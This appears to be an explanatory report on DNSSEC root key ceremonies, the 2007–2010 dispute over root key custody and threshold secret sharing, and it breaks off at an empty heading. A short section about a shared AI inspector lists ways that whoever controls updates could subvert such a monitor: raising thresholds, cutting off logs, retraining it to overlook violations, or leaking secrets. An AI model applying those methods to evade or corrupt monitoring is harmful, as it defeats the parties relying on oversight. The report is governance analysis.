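# DNSSEC root key ceremonies and the IANA stewardship transition as models of multi-party custody

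## The internet's root zone, its signing keys and its overseers

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as icann.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. At the top of the system is the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain (.org, .com, .pk and the rest) and where to find its records. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures that let software detect forged answers, and those signatures all depend on one master key. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that keeps this key, can use it only at a scripted and recorded "key ceremony" in which volunteers from outside the organisation take part. The United States government oversaw ICANN's management of the root zone until 1 October 2016, when it gave up that role in the "stewardship transition". The ceremonies and the transition provide a long public record of how parties with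 limited trust in one another can share custody of something they all need. That record bears on the newer question of whether rivals could jointly control the updates to an AI system that inspects them all.

### One lookup, and how a forgery enters

Suppose a user types www.icann.org into a phone. A small program in the phone's operating system sends a request for the site's IP address to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up addresses for users. Internet providers, employers and public services such as Quad9 run resolvers. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries one of the 13 root name servers, which 12 organisations operate. The root server returns only a list of the servers for .org. A .org server returns a list of the servers for icann.org, and one of those supplies the address. The resolver sends the address to the phone and keeps a copy for a limited time so it can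 answer the next request immediately.

The engineers who designed this system in the 1980s gave little thought to security. According to ICANN's introductory guide, *DNSSEC*, a resolver could check only that a reply appeared to come from the address it had queried, which an attacker can easily fake. A resolver that accepts a forged reply stores the false address and repeats it to everyone who asks, an attack known as cache poisoning. In ICANN's example, an attacker plants the address of a copied bank website in the resolver, and customers who type the bank's correct name arrive at the copy and enter their passwords there.

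### The chain of signatures

The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) close this gap with public key cryptography. The owner of a zone, meaning the set of records for one domain, signs the records with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Because the signatures cover the records rather than the connection, the check works whichever server delivers a record and however many caches it has passed through.

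A resolver still needs a way to check that a public key is genuine, since an attacker could forge that too. In DNSSEC, each zone confirms the keys of the zones below it. The .org zone contains a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of icann.org's key, and the root zone contains a fingerprint of .org's key. Each fingerprint is stored in a Delegation Signer (DS) record.

Most signed zones divide signing between two keys. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005), the standard that introduced the current version of DNSSEC, defines a key signing key (KSK) as one that signs other keys and a zone signing key (ZSK) as one that signs the zone's data. Resolvers treat the two alike. Operators separate them because the ZSK is needed whenever a record changes, whereas the KSK is needed so rarely that it can stay offline and last for years. At the root, the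 KSK signs only the published set of keys and the ZSK signs every other record, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Two different organisations hold the root keys, an arrangement that came out of a debate between 2007 and 2010.

For www.icann.org, a validating resolver (one that checks signatures) works down the chain as follows:

1. It begins with a trust anchor, a copy of the root's public KSK that is already in its configuration.
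2. It fetches the root's published set of keys and checks the KSK's signature on the set. It can now rely on the root's ZSK.
3. It fetches the DS record for .org from the root zone and checks the ZSK's signature on it.
4. It fetches .org's keys, finds the one that matches the fingerprint, and uses that key to confirm the rest of the set.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 one level down, with the DS record for icann.org and then icann.org's own keys, and finally checks the signature on the address.

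An attacker who sends a false address cannot sign it without icann.org's private key. Signing it with a substitute key fails because that key does not match the fingerprint in .org. Changing that fingerprint requires .org's private key, changing .org's fingerprint requires the root's ZSK, and replacing the ZSK requires the root's KSK. The attacker cannot substitute another KSK because the resolver had its copy of the public KSK before the exchange began. A thief with the private root KSK could certify their own ZSK and build a valid-looking chain for any name on the internet, but would still have to get the false records to a resolver.

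When a signature is missing, expired or wrong, the resolver classes the answer as "bogus" and returns an error instead of an address. Honest mistakes have the same result, and Arends and colleagues warned that configuration errors could make entire legitimate zones unreachable. Because signatures expire, the operators of a signed zone must keep producing new ones. The custodians of the root key must therefore both prevent wrongful signatures and make sure that rightful ones are produced on time.

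The trust anchor has to come from outside the system it protects. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, software vendors often ship it with their regular updates, and many resolvers can also adopt a new key automatically once it has appeared in the root zone, signed by the current key, for a set period. The current key, KSK-2024, has been signing since 11 October 2026. The protocol does not require anyone to accept it. Arends and colleagues write that local policy determines which keys to trust, and a resolver's operator may add other anchors or reject the root's. The root KSK has authority because resolver operators and their vendors continue to configure it.

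The chain also protects a name only if every link is in place. Pakistan's .pk was recently signed with DNSSEC, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that only one of the 158,561 .pk names scanned on 11 October 2026 validated fully. Another 1,230 had signed records but no fingerprint in the parent zone, so a resolver could not connect them to the root.

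### What a root signature proves

A valid DNSSEC signature shows that the holder of the zone's key published a record and that nobody has altered it since. DNSSEC can also prove that a name does not exist. It does not keep queries secret or defend against attackers who flood a server with traffic.

DNSSEC also does not show that the data are right. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), the rulebook for the root key, claims only that the data are consistent with the registry. DNSSEC cannot identify the legal entity behind a name, so a fraudster who registers a name that resembles a bank's can still sign it.

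The same limit applies at the root. If someone with authority over the root zone replaced the fingerprint for a country's domain with the fingerprint of a stranger's key, the root's ZSK would sign the new record like any other. Resolvers would accept it, and the stranger could issue valid answers for names throughout that domain. The KSK would play no part, since its holders sign keys, not entries. Key ceremonies cannot settle whether a domain is in the right hands or went there by a fair process. That is up to the people who decide what the root zone contains.

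### Hardware modules and shared secrets

Two techniques keep the root KSK out of any single person's control. One is the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it internally, so the key never has to leave the device in usable form. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a ceremony volunteer's account, explains that the root's HSMs never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires every operation with the private root KSK to take place inside a certified HSM. An HSM makes the key very hard to copy but does not by itself prevent misuse, because a person who can activate it can have it sign whatever they like.

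The other technique is the threshold scheme, in which any k of n holders can act together but fewer than k cannot. Physical locks can do this, but clumsily. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution uses 462 locks, one for each possible group of five. That group has no key to its lock, but the other six scientists each do. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

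Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial, a curve determined by a fixed number of its points. The secret is the curve's value at zero, and each holder receives its value at a different nonzero point. For any k holders to recover the secret, the polynomial must have degree k − 1. A 2-of-3 scheme therefore uses a straight line, which any two points determine.

Let the secret be 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13, so that the numbers run from 0 to 12 and then start again. The person who sets up the scheme picks a slope at random from those thirteen numbers and happens to get 3. The line is 5 + 3x, and the shares are:

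- first holder (x = 1): 5 + 3 = 8
- second holder (x = 2): 5 + 6 = 11
- third holder (x = 3): 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 1

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 8 to 1, a change of −7, which equals 6 modulo 13. That is 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from the first holder's point to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. Either of the other pairs gets the same result.

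The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 8. Every possible secret fits that, each with exactly one slope:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope it would require | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

All thirteen slopes were equally likely at the start, so all thirteen secrets remain equally likely, and the holder has learned nothing. If the rules excluded a slope of zero, however, the first holder could rule out 8 as the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, with slopes of zero or more, the holder would know from the same share that the secret was no larger than 8. The same argument applies to any k and to real keys, which are much longer numbers.

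In a k-of-n scheme, any k holders can act, and any n − k + 1 can block action by staying away. In a 2-of-3 scheme, for example, two holders can block the third. Shamir thought such schemes suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", because requiring unanimity would let any one member paralyse the group. For the root key, activating an HSM takes three of seven custodians, and recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven.

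In Shamir's own example of a threshold scheme, a company's cheque-signing machine reads cards from any three executives, assembles a temporary copy of the signing key, signs, and destroys the copy. The cards ensure that three people agreed to sign something, but the executives still depend on the machine to sign the cheque they intended and to erase the key afterwards.

### The organisations around the root

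ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, was incorporated in California in 1998. It is responsible for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, which consist of keeping the internet's central records of domain names, addresses and protocol numbers. Since 2016 an ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), has performed these functions under contract, using ICANN's staff and facilities. PTI vets changes to the root zone and operates the KSK. Verisign, an American company, is the root zone maintainer, which means it edits the zone file, signs it with the ZSK and distributes it to the root server operators.

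The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, oversaw the IANA functions until the 2016 transition. During preparations to sign the root, the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) described ICANN as providing the key signing service "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce".

A routine change shows how the remaining roles work together. IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* lists the addition of a DS record for the top-level domain .circle, completed on 29 June 2026. Under IANA's procedures, the domain's manager submits such a record, PTI checks it against the domain's published keys, and Verisign adds it to the root zone and signs it. PTI uses the root KSK on a separate, much slower schedule to sign the keys that Verisign will use.

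### A shared AI inspector

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that several parties let examine their activities and that reports only breaches of agreed rules. Two rival governments might, for instance, let one read the operating logs of their large data centres and announce only whether either side had exceeded an agreed limit on computing power. Each would learn whether the other was complying without seeing its secrets. Both would be relying parties, like a resolver operator who depends on signatures that somebody else produces. They would need to be able to trust the inspector after every inspector update, meaning any change to its model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its rules, its thresholds or the software around it. Whoever can make such a change can change what the inspector sees and reports. They could raise a threshold until a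 violation no longer counted, cut off a source of logs, retrain the model to overlook a pattern, or open a channel that carried one side's secrets to the other. A signature on the update would prove who had approved it and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that the new version judged both sides by the agreed rules.

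## Who should hold the root key: the debate of 2007 to 2010

Before 2010 the root zone was unsigned, but every change to it already needed the approval of the United States government. ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with NTIA, and Verisign maintained the root zone file under a separate cooperative agreement with the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008) describes the process for changing the root zone. The operator of a top-level domain sent a change request to ICANN, which processed it and passed it to NTIA. NTIA authorised the change and notified Verisign, which edited the file and distributed it to the root server operators.

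In a 2005 statement of principles, the US government said it would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes or modifications" to the root zone file. Thierry Moreau, a consultant, quoted that line in a comment on the blog of the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers. He called it the only agreed reason for scepticism about American governance of the DNS.

Signing the root would make American control harder to escape. Without signatures, a network operator who objected to a decision could load a different copy of the root zone, and its resolvers would work normally. Once those resolvers checked signatures, the operator would also have to change their trust anchor. Governments were particularly interested because most top-level domains at the time were country codes. The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007) argued that control of a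 country's domain had always been a sensitive issue, and that putting fingerprints of countries' keys in the root would make it more so.

There was also pressure to sign the root soon. By 2008 Sweden, Puerto Rico, Bulgaria and Brazil had signed their own domains, but these were "islands of trust" with no signed zone above them. Anyone who wanted to check signatures in several of these domains had to collect each one's key and keep it up to date. A single root key would make this unnecessary and give other domains a reason to sign. NTIA pointed out that the root's private keys would then need protection from theft.

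### The "master key" reports of 2007

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was paying for much of the American work on DNSSEC. In August 2006 the consulting firm DNK gave the department a report on obstacles to adoption. According to the Internet Governance Project, the firm listed ownership of the keys and trust in the American government's intentions among the likely difficulties.

That autumn DHS circulated a draft technical plan for signing the root, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two defence contractors. The Internet Governance Project reported that the draft went to 30 experts in eight countries in November, marked "not for further distribution", but still appeared on a public mailing list. The draft concentrated on a single "Root Key Operator", either a government agency or a contractor. As an alternative, it offered a few operators who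 would each sign the root with their own key. It also mentioned splitting one key among several holders, but discounted the idea.

On 30 March 2007, the German news service heise online reported that DHS wanted the key "solidly in the hands of the US government" (Ermert and Morris, 2007, *Department of Homeland and Security wants master key for DNS*). Bernard Turcotte, president of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, had raised the matter at an ICANN meeting in Lisbon, where he said that managers of country domains were concerned. The European Commission was discussing it with member states. Ermert and Morris also noted that giving the key to ICANN would leave the government with even less incentive to give up its oversight.

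DHS denied the report. In *Owning The Keys To The Internet*, Douglas Maughan, who managed the department's cybersecurity research, told Waterman (2007) that the draft did not propose who the operator should be, and he called the controversy "silly". He said a revised version would make clear that a non-governmental organisation or a foreign government agency could take the role. In *IP Block 99/8 (DHS insanity - offtopic)*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Marcus Sachs (2007) wrote that the heise article had the facts wrong and that nobody had yet chosen an operator. Sachs had helped write the White House cybersecurity strategy that led to the funding.

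The denials were narrowly correct, since nobody produced a passage in which DHS claimed the key for itself. The Internet Governance Project, a critic of American control, later concluded that the story rested "largely on perception". But Waterman read the draft as leaving a choice between a government agency and a contractor, and either could have left the key under American authority. Turcotte told Waterman that the United States had handled its oversight very well, but he worried that it could go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

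### A separate key for each operator

The Internet Governance Project published a rival plan on 17 May 2007. Kuerbis and Mueller (2007), in *Securing The Root*, wanted to reduce American control without handing the root to a group of governments. They proposed a small number of non-governmental Root Key Operators, each with its own KSK and its own ZSK. The Internet Governance Project explained the procedure:

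1. Each operator generates its keys, sends the public halves to the root zone maintainer, and distributes its public KSK to the world as a trust anchor.
2. The maintainer combines all the public keys into one set, and every operator signs the whole set.
3. Each operator signs a copy of the root zone with its own ZSK and returns it.
4. The maintainer merges the copies into one file that carries every operator's signatures, and publishes it.

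A resolver could accept the zone after verifying it with any one operator's key. No minimum number of operators had to agree, and if one had an outage, resolvers could rely on another. A cautious resolver operator could also require checks against several keys. In effect, each resolver operator would set its own threshold, whereas in Shamir's scheme the person who creates the shares sets one for everybody.

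A single dishonest operator could sign an altered root zone and mislead every resolver that trusted only that operator's key. Kuerbis and Mueller proposed an audit to address this. The maintainer would compare the signed copies before publication and identify any operator whose copy differed, while the operators would check the merged file for unauthorized changes by the maintainer. No government would take part at any stage. Kuerbis and Mueller argued that outsiders could do any checking a government might do, provided the process was open enough.

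Readers of the proposal asked what would happen if an operator refused to sign an entry. One thought operators would have little choice but to sign blindly whatever the maintainer gave them. Moreau objected that if the maintainer ruled on which operator was right, it would have authority over all of them. He suggested that the maintainer merge the copies mechanically, leave any disagreement visible in the signatures, and switch DNSSEC off if too few operators cooperated. The Project replied that an operator who objected to a change could pursue its rights under its contract with ICANN. This left ICANN in control of the root zone's contents, though the Project hoped it would confine itself to technical checks. The Project called the removal of Commerce Department oversight "the big gain".

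### The designs in NTIA's 2008 inquiry

In October 2008 NTIA asked the public whether to sign the root and who should do it. Trials by ICANN, Verisign and others had shown that signing was technically feasible, but NTIA said the trials had not addressed the policy questions, especially key management. Its notice described six possible models.

| Model | Edits the zone file | Signs the file with the ZSK | Holds the KSK |
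|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verisign | Verisign | An unnamed third party |
| 2 | Verisign | Verisign, using a ZSK that the KSK holder generates | An unnamed third party |
| 3 | Verisign | The KSK holder | An unnamed third party |
| 4 (close to ICANN's proposal) | ICANN | ICANN | ICANN |
| 5 (close to Verisign's proposal) | Verisign | Verisign | Verisign |
| 6 (shown as a variant of model 1) | Verisign | Verisign | Several parties, of whom a minimum number must act together |

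Under all six models, NTIA would keep its power of approval, which would extend to changes in the root's set of keys. Model 6 was a threshold scheme that NTIA called "M of N", citing Shamir's paper among others. NTIA said the scheme could be combined with any of the other models, but applied it only to the rarely used KSK because every extra participant would complicate the work. It gave three of five as an example and left the actual numbers open.

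ICANN had submitted its proposal on 2 September 2008. ICANN would check each change and, once NTIA approved, edit the root zone file and sign it with keys that it alone held. Verisign would only distribute the result. No outside key holder would have to agree, so a dispute could stop a change only if NTIA withheld approval. In slides for network operators that October, Richard Lamb, who ran ICANN's DNSSEC programme, argued that the organisation that vets a domain's keys should also sign them, so that the keys never pass to another organisation where someone might corrupt them (Lamb, 2008). He argued that a separate signer would add a link to the chain and perhaps another point of failure. He also noted that whoever held the ZSK could always change the zone's contents.

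Verisign's proposal followed three weeks later, on 22 or 23 September (NTIA's pages give both dates). NTIA matched it to model 5, which leaves out its most distinctive feature. As the Internet Governance Project summarised it, Verisign would hold the ZSK and sign the zone, but the organisations that ran the root servers would share control of the KSK, and any five of them could authorise its use. They would approve a year's twelve key sets in advance, and Verisign would store them and publish them as needed. If fewer than five agreed, there would be no new key sets, but the stored ones would last until the year ran out. Signing in advance would have protected the root against a sudden dispute or a missed meeting. It would also have limited the operators' influence to one occasion a year, because they could not withdraw signatures they had already authorised, even if they came to distrust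 Verisign.

The Project welcomed the threshold but thought five was too low. It counted 13 root server operators, of which ten were subject to American law and six were under substantial influence from the American government, as agencies or through contracts. Those six could have reached a threshold of five by themselves. The Project wanted the number to exceed six and preferably ten. With a threshold of eleven, every use of the key would have needed at least one operator from outside the United States, but any three operators could then have stopped the root from being signed. With a threshold of five, it would have taken nine to do so. (Verisign appears twice in this count because it ran two servers. By organisation, nine of the twelve were American.)

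A reader signing as McTim objected that the operators already included universities, non-profit bodies and companies, and asked who else could and would bear the cost. The Project answered that key holders would not have to run root servers. It conceded that choosing a threshold needed far more analysis, but kept to its main point that the holders' independence mattered more than what kind of organisation they were.

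NTIA received more than 50 submissions. NTIA's *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC* (2008) lists the chairs of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the DNSSEC standards, and of its sister body, the Internet Architecture Board. It also lists the registries for the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands, Canada and the Czech Republic, and companies including Google, PayPal, Comcast and AT&T. Kuerbis and Moreau both took part. Signing the root had wide support, and the argument was over who should hold the root key. RIPE (the European network operators' forum), Nominet (which runs .uk) and the Public Interest Registry (which runs .org) had called for a signed root before the inquiry began.

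### One key each for ICANN and Verisign

The U.S. Department of Commerce chose neither proposal. It issued draft requirements in August 2009 and final ones in October. Its *Testing and Implementation Requirements for the Initial Deployment of DNSSEC* (2009) added signing to the existing process to minimise "changes of responsibilities among the involved parties". The department wanted a signed root by the end of the year and presented this approach as the quickest secure way to get one.

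ICANN and Verisign's *Final Report on DNSSEC Deployment Testing and Evaluation in the Root Zone* (2010) describes the division of work. ICANN, which already received requests from top-level domains, would collect their key fingerprints and be "solely responsible" for the KSK. Verisign, which already edited and distributed the root zone file, would be solely responsible for the ZSK. The Commerce Department would authorise each new fingerprint, as it did other changes, and each set of keys that ICANN signed.

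DNSSEC allows one organisation to hold both of a zone's keys. ICANN's proposal would have taken the editing of the root zone away from Verisign, and model 5 would have left ICANN with no key. Splitting the root's two keys gave each contractor one and let both keep the work they were already doing.

The arrangement gave each organisation some power to check the other, but it did not require both to approve every signature. Verisign could sign a false record with its current ZSK without asking ICANN, which is the risk Lamb had pointed out. ICANN could check Verisign mainly by controlling which ZSKs the KSK certified. ICANN could also certify a ZSK of its own, but Verisign produced the file the root servers published.

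The government's role grew. Under the May 2010 edition of IANA's practice statement, ICANN managed even the rulebook for the KSK with "guidance and direction" from the Commerce Department. To approve a signed set of keys, NTIA staff were to log in to Verisign's website using the certificates on their government identity cards. ICANN and Verisign had not yet tested this step with NTIA when they wrote their final report in May, because the card equipment had only just arrived. The fallback was a digitally signed email.

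### Community representatives and the first ceremony

The settlement made ICANN solely responsible for the KSK, which ruled out sharing it among organisations, but ICANN still gave outsiders a role. ICANN's *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010), dated 8 April, invited "recognized members of the DNS technical community" to help generate, back up and use the root key. The stated purpose was to improve confidence in DNSSEC and its acceptance. Lamb (2010), in *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management*, presented the details to European network operators on 3 May. Fourteen volunteers would serve as crypto officers, seven at each of two facilities on the American east and west coasts, and seven more would hold shares of the recovery key. Their ceremonies would be filmed and audited. The arrangement was provisional until ICANN had seen how the first ceremony went. If it succeeded,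 volunteers would serve for a year at a time.

ICANN chose the volunteers from people who had submitted statements of interest, excluding anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the Commerce Department. The 21 people listed in ICANN's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) came from 18 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil, Benin and Nepal. At least five had sent comments to NTIA in 2008, among them Vinton Cerf of Google and Olaf Kolkman, who wrote as chair of the Internet Architecture Board.

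The selection partly met the objection to Verisign's plan. Only four of the 21 volunteers were American, with no more than two in any group of seven, so Americans alone could not supply the three crypto officers needed to activate an HSM. The volunteers were otherwise much less independent than the Root Key Operators of 2007. They held no root keys of their own and took part as individuals, without organisational backing. ICANN selected them and owned the process they were there to make credible, and both facilities were in the United States.

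While ICANN recruited and rehearsed, the root server operators tested the effect of a signed root on live traffic. They introduced it a few servers at a time, in a form that resolvers could not validate, so nobody could depend on the signatures and the engineers could withdraw them without breaking anything. ICANN and Verisign found no harmful effects and asked NTIA for permission to proceed. On 9 June, NTIA announced in *Availability of Testing and Evaluation Report and Intent To Proceed* (2010) that it intended to begin the final stages.

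ICANN held the first ceremony on 16 June 2010 at a secure facility in Culpeper, Virginia. Lauren Price of the Public Interest Registry reported the same day that 14 community representatives had taken part. ICANN and Verisign had asked NTIA to acknowledge the key from this ceremony as "authentic and proper" before Verisign used it. They had set 15 July as the target for a fully signed root. Signing began that month, about half a year after the Commerce Department's original goal.

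## The custodians, safes and thresholds

The custody system has kept the same basic layout since ICANN set it up in 2010. PTI operates two key management facilities, one in Culpeper, Virginia, where the first ceremony took place, and one in El Segundo, California, the site of *Root KSK Ceremony 56* in February 2025. Both hold the root KSK in HSMs, so either can sign if the other is unavailable. Outside volunteers, called trusted community representatives (TCRs), still fill 21 posts: seven crypto officers at each facility and seven recovery key share holders who serve both. PTI and ICANN employees fill the other roles.

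### Using the key and restoring it

Each of a facility's seven crypto officers has a smartcard, and activating an HSM to sign with the root KSK requires inserting any three of the seven cards. Each card stays at the facility in a tamper-evident bag inside a safe deposit box, and the officer keeps the key to the box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also requires three officers to stay for as long as the HSM is active. Nobody may serve as an officer at both facilities, so all three have to come from the same group of seven.

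Restoring the key from a backup requires five of the seven recovery key share holders. PTI keeps encrypted copies of the KSK in a safe at each facility in case the HSMs fail. A "storage master key" decrypts them, and each holder has one of its seven shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) tells holders to keep their shares in a bank safe deposit box or somewhere similar. They must prove every year that they still have them. Since March 2024 the policy has also covered a second make of HSM, whose backups depend on a "domain key" with the same five-of-seven threshold.

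Share holders have no part in routine signing. Five of them could rebuild the storage master key but would have nothing to decrypt, because the backups stay in the facilities' safes. Three crypto officers can activate an HSM but cannot extract the KSK from it. Recovery is the more dangerous power, since anyone with both the storage master key and a backup could make another working copy of the KSK. That is a good reason for the higher threshold, but a higher threshold also makes recovery easier to block. Three absent share holders can prevent it, whereas five officers would have to be absent to stop a facility from signing.

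### From the ceremony room to the deposit box

The procedure divides each facility into seven tiers, and nobody can reach a higher tier without passing through the lower ones.

| Tier | What is there | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The areas between the outside world and the ceremony room | A ceremony administrator, an internal witness or a system administrator, alone |
| 4 | The ceremony room | An internal witness together with a ceremony administrator or a system administrator |
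| 5 | The safe room, a cage that opens only onto the ceremony room | A ceremony administrator together with an internal witness |
| 6 | The equipment safe and the credentials safe | A different safe security controller for each safe |
| 7 | The HSMs in the equipment safe and the deposit boxes in the credentials safe | Crypto officers, with the ceremony administrator's help to open the boxes |

The ceremony administrator runs the event, the internal witness attests that it followed the procedure, and system administrators look after the equipment. All of them are staff. Each safe security controller knows the combination of one safe but has no other access, so an administrator and a witness must escort the controller to it. The administrator and witness can reach the safes but do not know the combinations. The rules for entering tiers 4 and 5 also apply to staying there, so neither an administrator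 nor a witness may remain alone.

Each deposit box has two locks. The crypto officer's "tenant key" opens one, and the administrator's "guard key", which fits every box at the facility, opens the other. An officer cannot open a box without the administrator, who should not be able to open one without the officer. The guard key rule also appears in a later edition, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024).

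Under IANA's practice statement, reaching and activating an HSM takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, two safe security controllers and three crypto officers. For a signing ceremony, the procedure adds a second internal witness and a system administrator, bringing the minimum to nine. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles. People who help control the KSK may not help control the ZSK, and auditors may not help control either.

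The practice statement also requires three crypto officers to be present whenever anyone opens a deposit box. For administrative work, the procedure requires fewer officers, with at least two present when one hands over a box to another and at least one when staff recover from a missing key.

### The published PIN

An HSM may prompt for a PIN with each smartcard. The PIN is 11223344 for every card, and IANA publishes it in the policy.

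The policy gives no reason for this choice, but the rest of the system suggests one. A PIN normally protects a card that its owner carries and might lose, but these cards stay in sealed bags inside locked boxes, and anyone who has three of them has already got past the main controls. A secret PIN would also create another way for a ceremony to fail, because an officer might use it only once or twice a year, and forgetting it could make the card useless.

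The drawback is that the HSM cannot check whether an officer agrees. Because the PIN is public, the HSM needs only the officer's card, which is in ICANN's safe, whereas a private PIN would also require something only the officer knew. Ensuring the officers' consent therefore depends on the deposit box staying shut until they open it.

### The volunteers

The 21 TCRs on ICANN's current list come from 17 countries. The officers for the eastern facility are from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Those for the western facility are from Tanzania, Germany, the Philippines, Sweden, Iceland, Brazil and Mauritius. The share holders are from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, with two from the United States. No country has more than one officer at either facility, and the threshold is three.

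No country has a permanent seat. Dmitry Burkov of Russia was a crypto officer from 2010 until 2023, when Ralf Weber of Germany replaced him, and none of the 21 representatives is now Russian. The only Chinese representative, Jiankang Yao, holds a recovery share and so takes no part in routine signing. Another 12 people, five of them American, are on a reserve list.

IANA still chooses volunteers from statements of interest and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The rule no longer includes ICANN's 2010 bar on affiliates of the U.S. Department of Commerce. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA publishes the names and citizenship of those it selects but keeps details such as their references confidential. Outsiders can therefore see who holds the posts but have little basis for judging IANA's choices.

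Under the practice statement, people in trusted roles must prove their identity in person and pass a background check that covers at least three years. IANA checks their employment, references and education, and their credit records where national law allows. It repeats the checks at least every five years.

Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA expects a crypto officer to attend one or two ceremonies a year, help activate the HSM, observe the proceedings and attest that the ceremony was conducted properly. In a call for volunteers, Kim Davies of IANA described the representatives as "ambassadors" who report back to the technical community. The role therefore combines control over the key with public reporting on how ICANN uses it.

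At first the volunteers paid their own travel costs. When ICANN advertised the role on an African network operators' mailing list in April 2010, Stéphane Bortzmeyer replied that paying for travel would be "a big issue" for most African operators. ICANN still found volunteers from Benin and Burkina Faso that year, but the policy favoured people who could afford the travel or whose employers would pay for it. Reimbursement began in 2014, according to IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA now offers to pay for flights and accommodation, plus a stipend for incidental costs.

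In 2010 ICANN planned one-year terms, and the practice statement still refers to "limited terms". But 16 of the original 21 served for more than a decade, and four (Yao, Subramanian Moonesamy, Ondřej Surý and Bevil Wooding) are still in post. Fourteen of the current 21, including all seven eastern officers, took up their posts in 2022 or later. Long service helps volunteers notice anything unusual, but it may also bring them closer to the staff they are supposed to watch.

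Under the procedure, none of them is "contractually bound" to carry out their duties for the KSK operator. An officer who distrusts a planned ceremony can therefore stay at home without breaching a contract. This protects the officers' independence, but it also leaves ICANN with no contract to enforce if they stay away for a worse reason. Davies asks them to stay ready for ceremonies at short notice, but ICANN protects itself mainly by having more people than it needs. Its list shows nobody holding the seventh recovery share between the end of Dan Kaminsky's service in 2021 and the start of David Lawrence's in 2022. Six holders remained, one more than recovery requires.

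### Testing the one-in-a-million claim

The practice statement claims that these combinations of people keep the probability of a colluding group below one in a million if 5% of trusted persons are dishonest. IANA does not show how it reached the figure. This report's own calculation, which follows, gives each person an independent 5% chance of being dishonest and works out the probability that the people in post at one facility include enough dishonest ones to activate an HSM.

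If each of the seven crypto officers independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all seven are honest is 69.8% (0.95 to the seventh power). The chance of exactly one dishonest officer is 25.7%, of exactly two is 4.1%, and of at least three is 0.38%.

The group would also need a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and a controller for each safe. The procedure requires at least two people for each of these four staff roles, and the group needs only one dishonest person in each. The chance that both people in a role are honest is 90.25%, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75%. The chance of having at least one dishonest person in all four roles is 0.0975 to the fourth power, or about 90 in a million. Multiplying that by the officers' 0.38% gives a chance of about 3.4 in ten million for the whole group.

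IANA's claim therefore holds with the minimum staff, even if the calculation covers both facilities, which roughly doubles the figure to 0.7 in a million. But the preferred staffing is four administrators and four witnesses in total. If all eight can work at a facility, then for each role the chance of at least one dishonest person rises to 18.5%, and the overall figure rises to 1.2 in a million for that facility alone. Extra staff make it easier to hold a ceremony when people are ill or travelling, but they also give conspirators more people to recruit.

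The recovery route is harder to judge because the claim covers "any of these constellations". The chance that at least five of the seven share holders are dishonest is six in a million, which is over the limit if IANA counts the share holders alone. But they would also need an administrator, a witness and the equipment safe's controller to fetch a backup, and including those three roles lowers the chance to about six in a billion.

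| Case (one facility) | Dishonesty rate | Chance per million |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staff and three officers | 5% | 0.34 |
| Four administrators, four witnesses and three officers | 5% | 1.2 |
| Minimum staff and three officers | 10% | 33 |
| All staff cooperate, and three officers are dishonest | 5% | 3,800 |

The 5% rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Doubling the rate makes collusion about a hundred times as likely, because collusion requires seven dishonest people and the doubling applies to each of them.

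Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if one person's dishonesty is unrelated to another's. The staff work for closely linked organisations and answer to the same managers and courts. If an employer or a court ordered all of them to cooperate, the staff roles would provide no protection, and only the officers' 0.38% would remain, or about 1 in 270. It would be harder to compel officers from seven countries with a single order, but they must travel to the United States to use their keys, and American courts could order them to cooperate while they are there.

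The calculation also assumes that the doors open only for the required combination of people. System administrators keep the codes for programming the access control and intrusion detection systems, so a dishonest one might be able to help a group get in without that combination.

### Opening a box without its officer

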